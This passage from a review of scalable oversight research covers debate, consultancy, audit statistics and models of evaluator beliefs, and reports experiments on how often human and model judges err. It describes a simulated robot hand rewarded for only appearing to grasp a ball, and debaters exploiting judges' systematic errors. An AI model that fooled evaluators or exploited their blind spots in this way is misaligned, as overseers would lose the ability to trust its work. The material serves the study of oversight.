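The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, and she accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ. The paper proves that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. If the claim is true and the model answers each question adequately with probability at least a, she accepts after n checks with probability at least (ac)^n. Adding checks therefore lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but raises the chance of rejecting a true one.

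A random audit works badly under this scheme. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent passes a check on one random study with probability 0.99, so q = 0.99. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and the model must pass 332 checks to be accepted. But an expert who makes independent mistakes a tenth of the time will almost certainly reject a correct mark long before the 332nd check. The audit with nine extra votes avoids this problem because it does not treat her first disagreement as final.

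The scheme works much better when each check can expose a false claim with high probability. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer has to verify the product of two matrices. Repeating the full multiplication would expose any error, but the reviewer is assumed to make a mistake in it 6.2 per cent of the time, above the 5 per cent target. She can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five of these easier checks together accept a wrong product with probability at most 3.3 per cent and a correct one with probability at least 91 per cent. The advantage depends on the assumed difficulty of the two tasks, since full multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as demanding.

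Systematic errors are a problem for these guarantees because c has to hold for every question and every answer the model might give. If the model can steer the dialogue to even one question that people always misjudge, c is zero and passed checks provide no assurance. Irving's assumption allows such questions as long as they are rare. The deliberation paper also takes q and c as given. Its simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they do not estimate c for human reviewers.

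### Inferring what the evaluator believed

Developers sometimes know where judges go wrong. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, and they rewarded that too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a reward as a judgement of what the person believed had happened. If developers know that the person thought the hand was grasping the ball, her mistaken approval is still evidence that she wants the ball grasped.

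In their formal model, each behaviour has features, such as "the ball is grasped", and the person assigns each feature i an unknown value rᵢ. If bᵢ(o) is how strongly she believes feature i to be present when she sees observation o, her score is

score(o) = Σ bᵢ(o)·rᵢ.

The true value of the behaviour has the same form but uses the actual features instead of the believed ones. The developers find the values rᵢ from the scores, then apply them to what the system actually did.

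This can fail even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Suppose two features are "the ball is grasped" and "the ball is undamaged", and every video leads her to believe either both or neither. Her scores then depend only on the sum of the two values. A video that led her to believe only one would separate the two values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity of this kind affects the value of any possible behaviour. This holds, for example, when her beliefs span the combinations of features that can occur. With 20 features and exact scores, 20 observations with linearly independent beliefs would be enough.

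This count doesn't include the human data needed to model her beliefs. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify those beliefs exactly, or even list all the features she cares about. They prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and scores that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from a large AI system's internal representations. The work is theoretical, and applying it this way would mean relying on an AI system to describe how people misunderstand AI systems.

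### How often human judges are wrong

Experiments with human judges have found error rates well above 10 per cent. The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their AI debaters were weak. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74 per cent after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40 per cent of the time. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, the experimenters had hired half of New York University's debate team. With AI debaters, judges were about as accurate after debate (78 per cent) as after consultancy (80 per cent).

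*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison but used language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It was clearly better than having the judge answer without help only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

Later experiments examined judges' prior beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in 448 consultancy sessions. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.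 Judges were overconfident in both settings, though less so after debates.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and had 507 people judge claims about little-known technologies. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. On a related question that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this could easily have been chance.

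Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges, which other researchers had suggested as a defence against debaters who exploit systematic errors. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any panel method. No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of language-model judges, even with larger panels. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

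If every judge were right 57.6 per cent of the time on every question, independently of the others, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 17 at an accuracy of 70 per cent. But an average of 57.6 per cent probably includes questions that most people get wrong, and on those, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Agreement between judges is easier to measure than accuracy because you don't need to know the correct answers. In 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its contractors agreed on which of two responses was better about 73 per cent of the time. If each comparison had a correct answer and the contractors' errors were independent, this would imply an error rate of about 16 per cent. The true rate could be much higher, because judges who make the same mistake also agree.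 Judgements of single steps in an argument may be no more consistent. The deliberation paper cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

Judges also tend to favour an answer they have already seen. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to check. Participants with the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without them 74 per cent. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75 per cent.

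After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Many took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. These were non-experts checking an old model, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker with expert judges or better protocols. The longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier experiment with 192 people, in which showing them arguments for both answers improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

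Confirmation bias makes an audit too lenient. Suppose the expert never rejects a correct mark but approves half of the wrong ones because she has seen the model's reasoning. If these lapses are independent, a model with an error rate of 1 per cent appears to have one of 0.5 per cent, and the zero-failure audit needs 598 judgements instead of 299. If she always approves a particular kind of wrong mark, no number of judgements will reveal that kind of error. The researcher can reduce this risk without adding judgements by having the expert judge each study before she sees the model's mark. That won't help if she can guess the mark or would have made the same mistake on her own.
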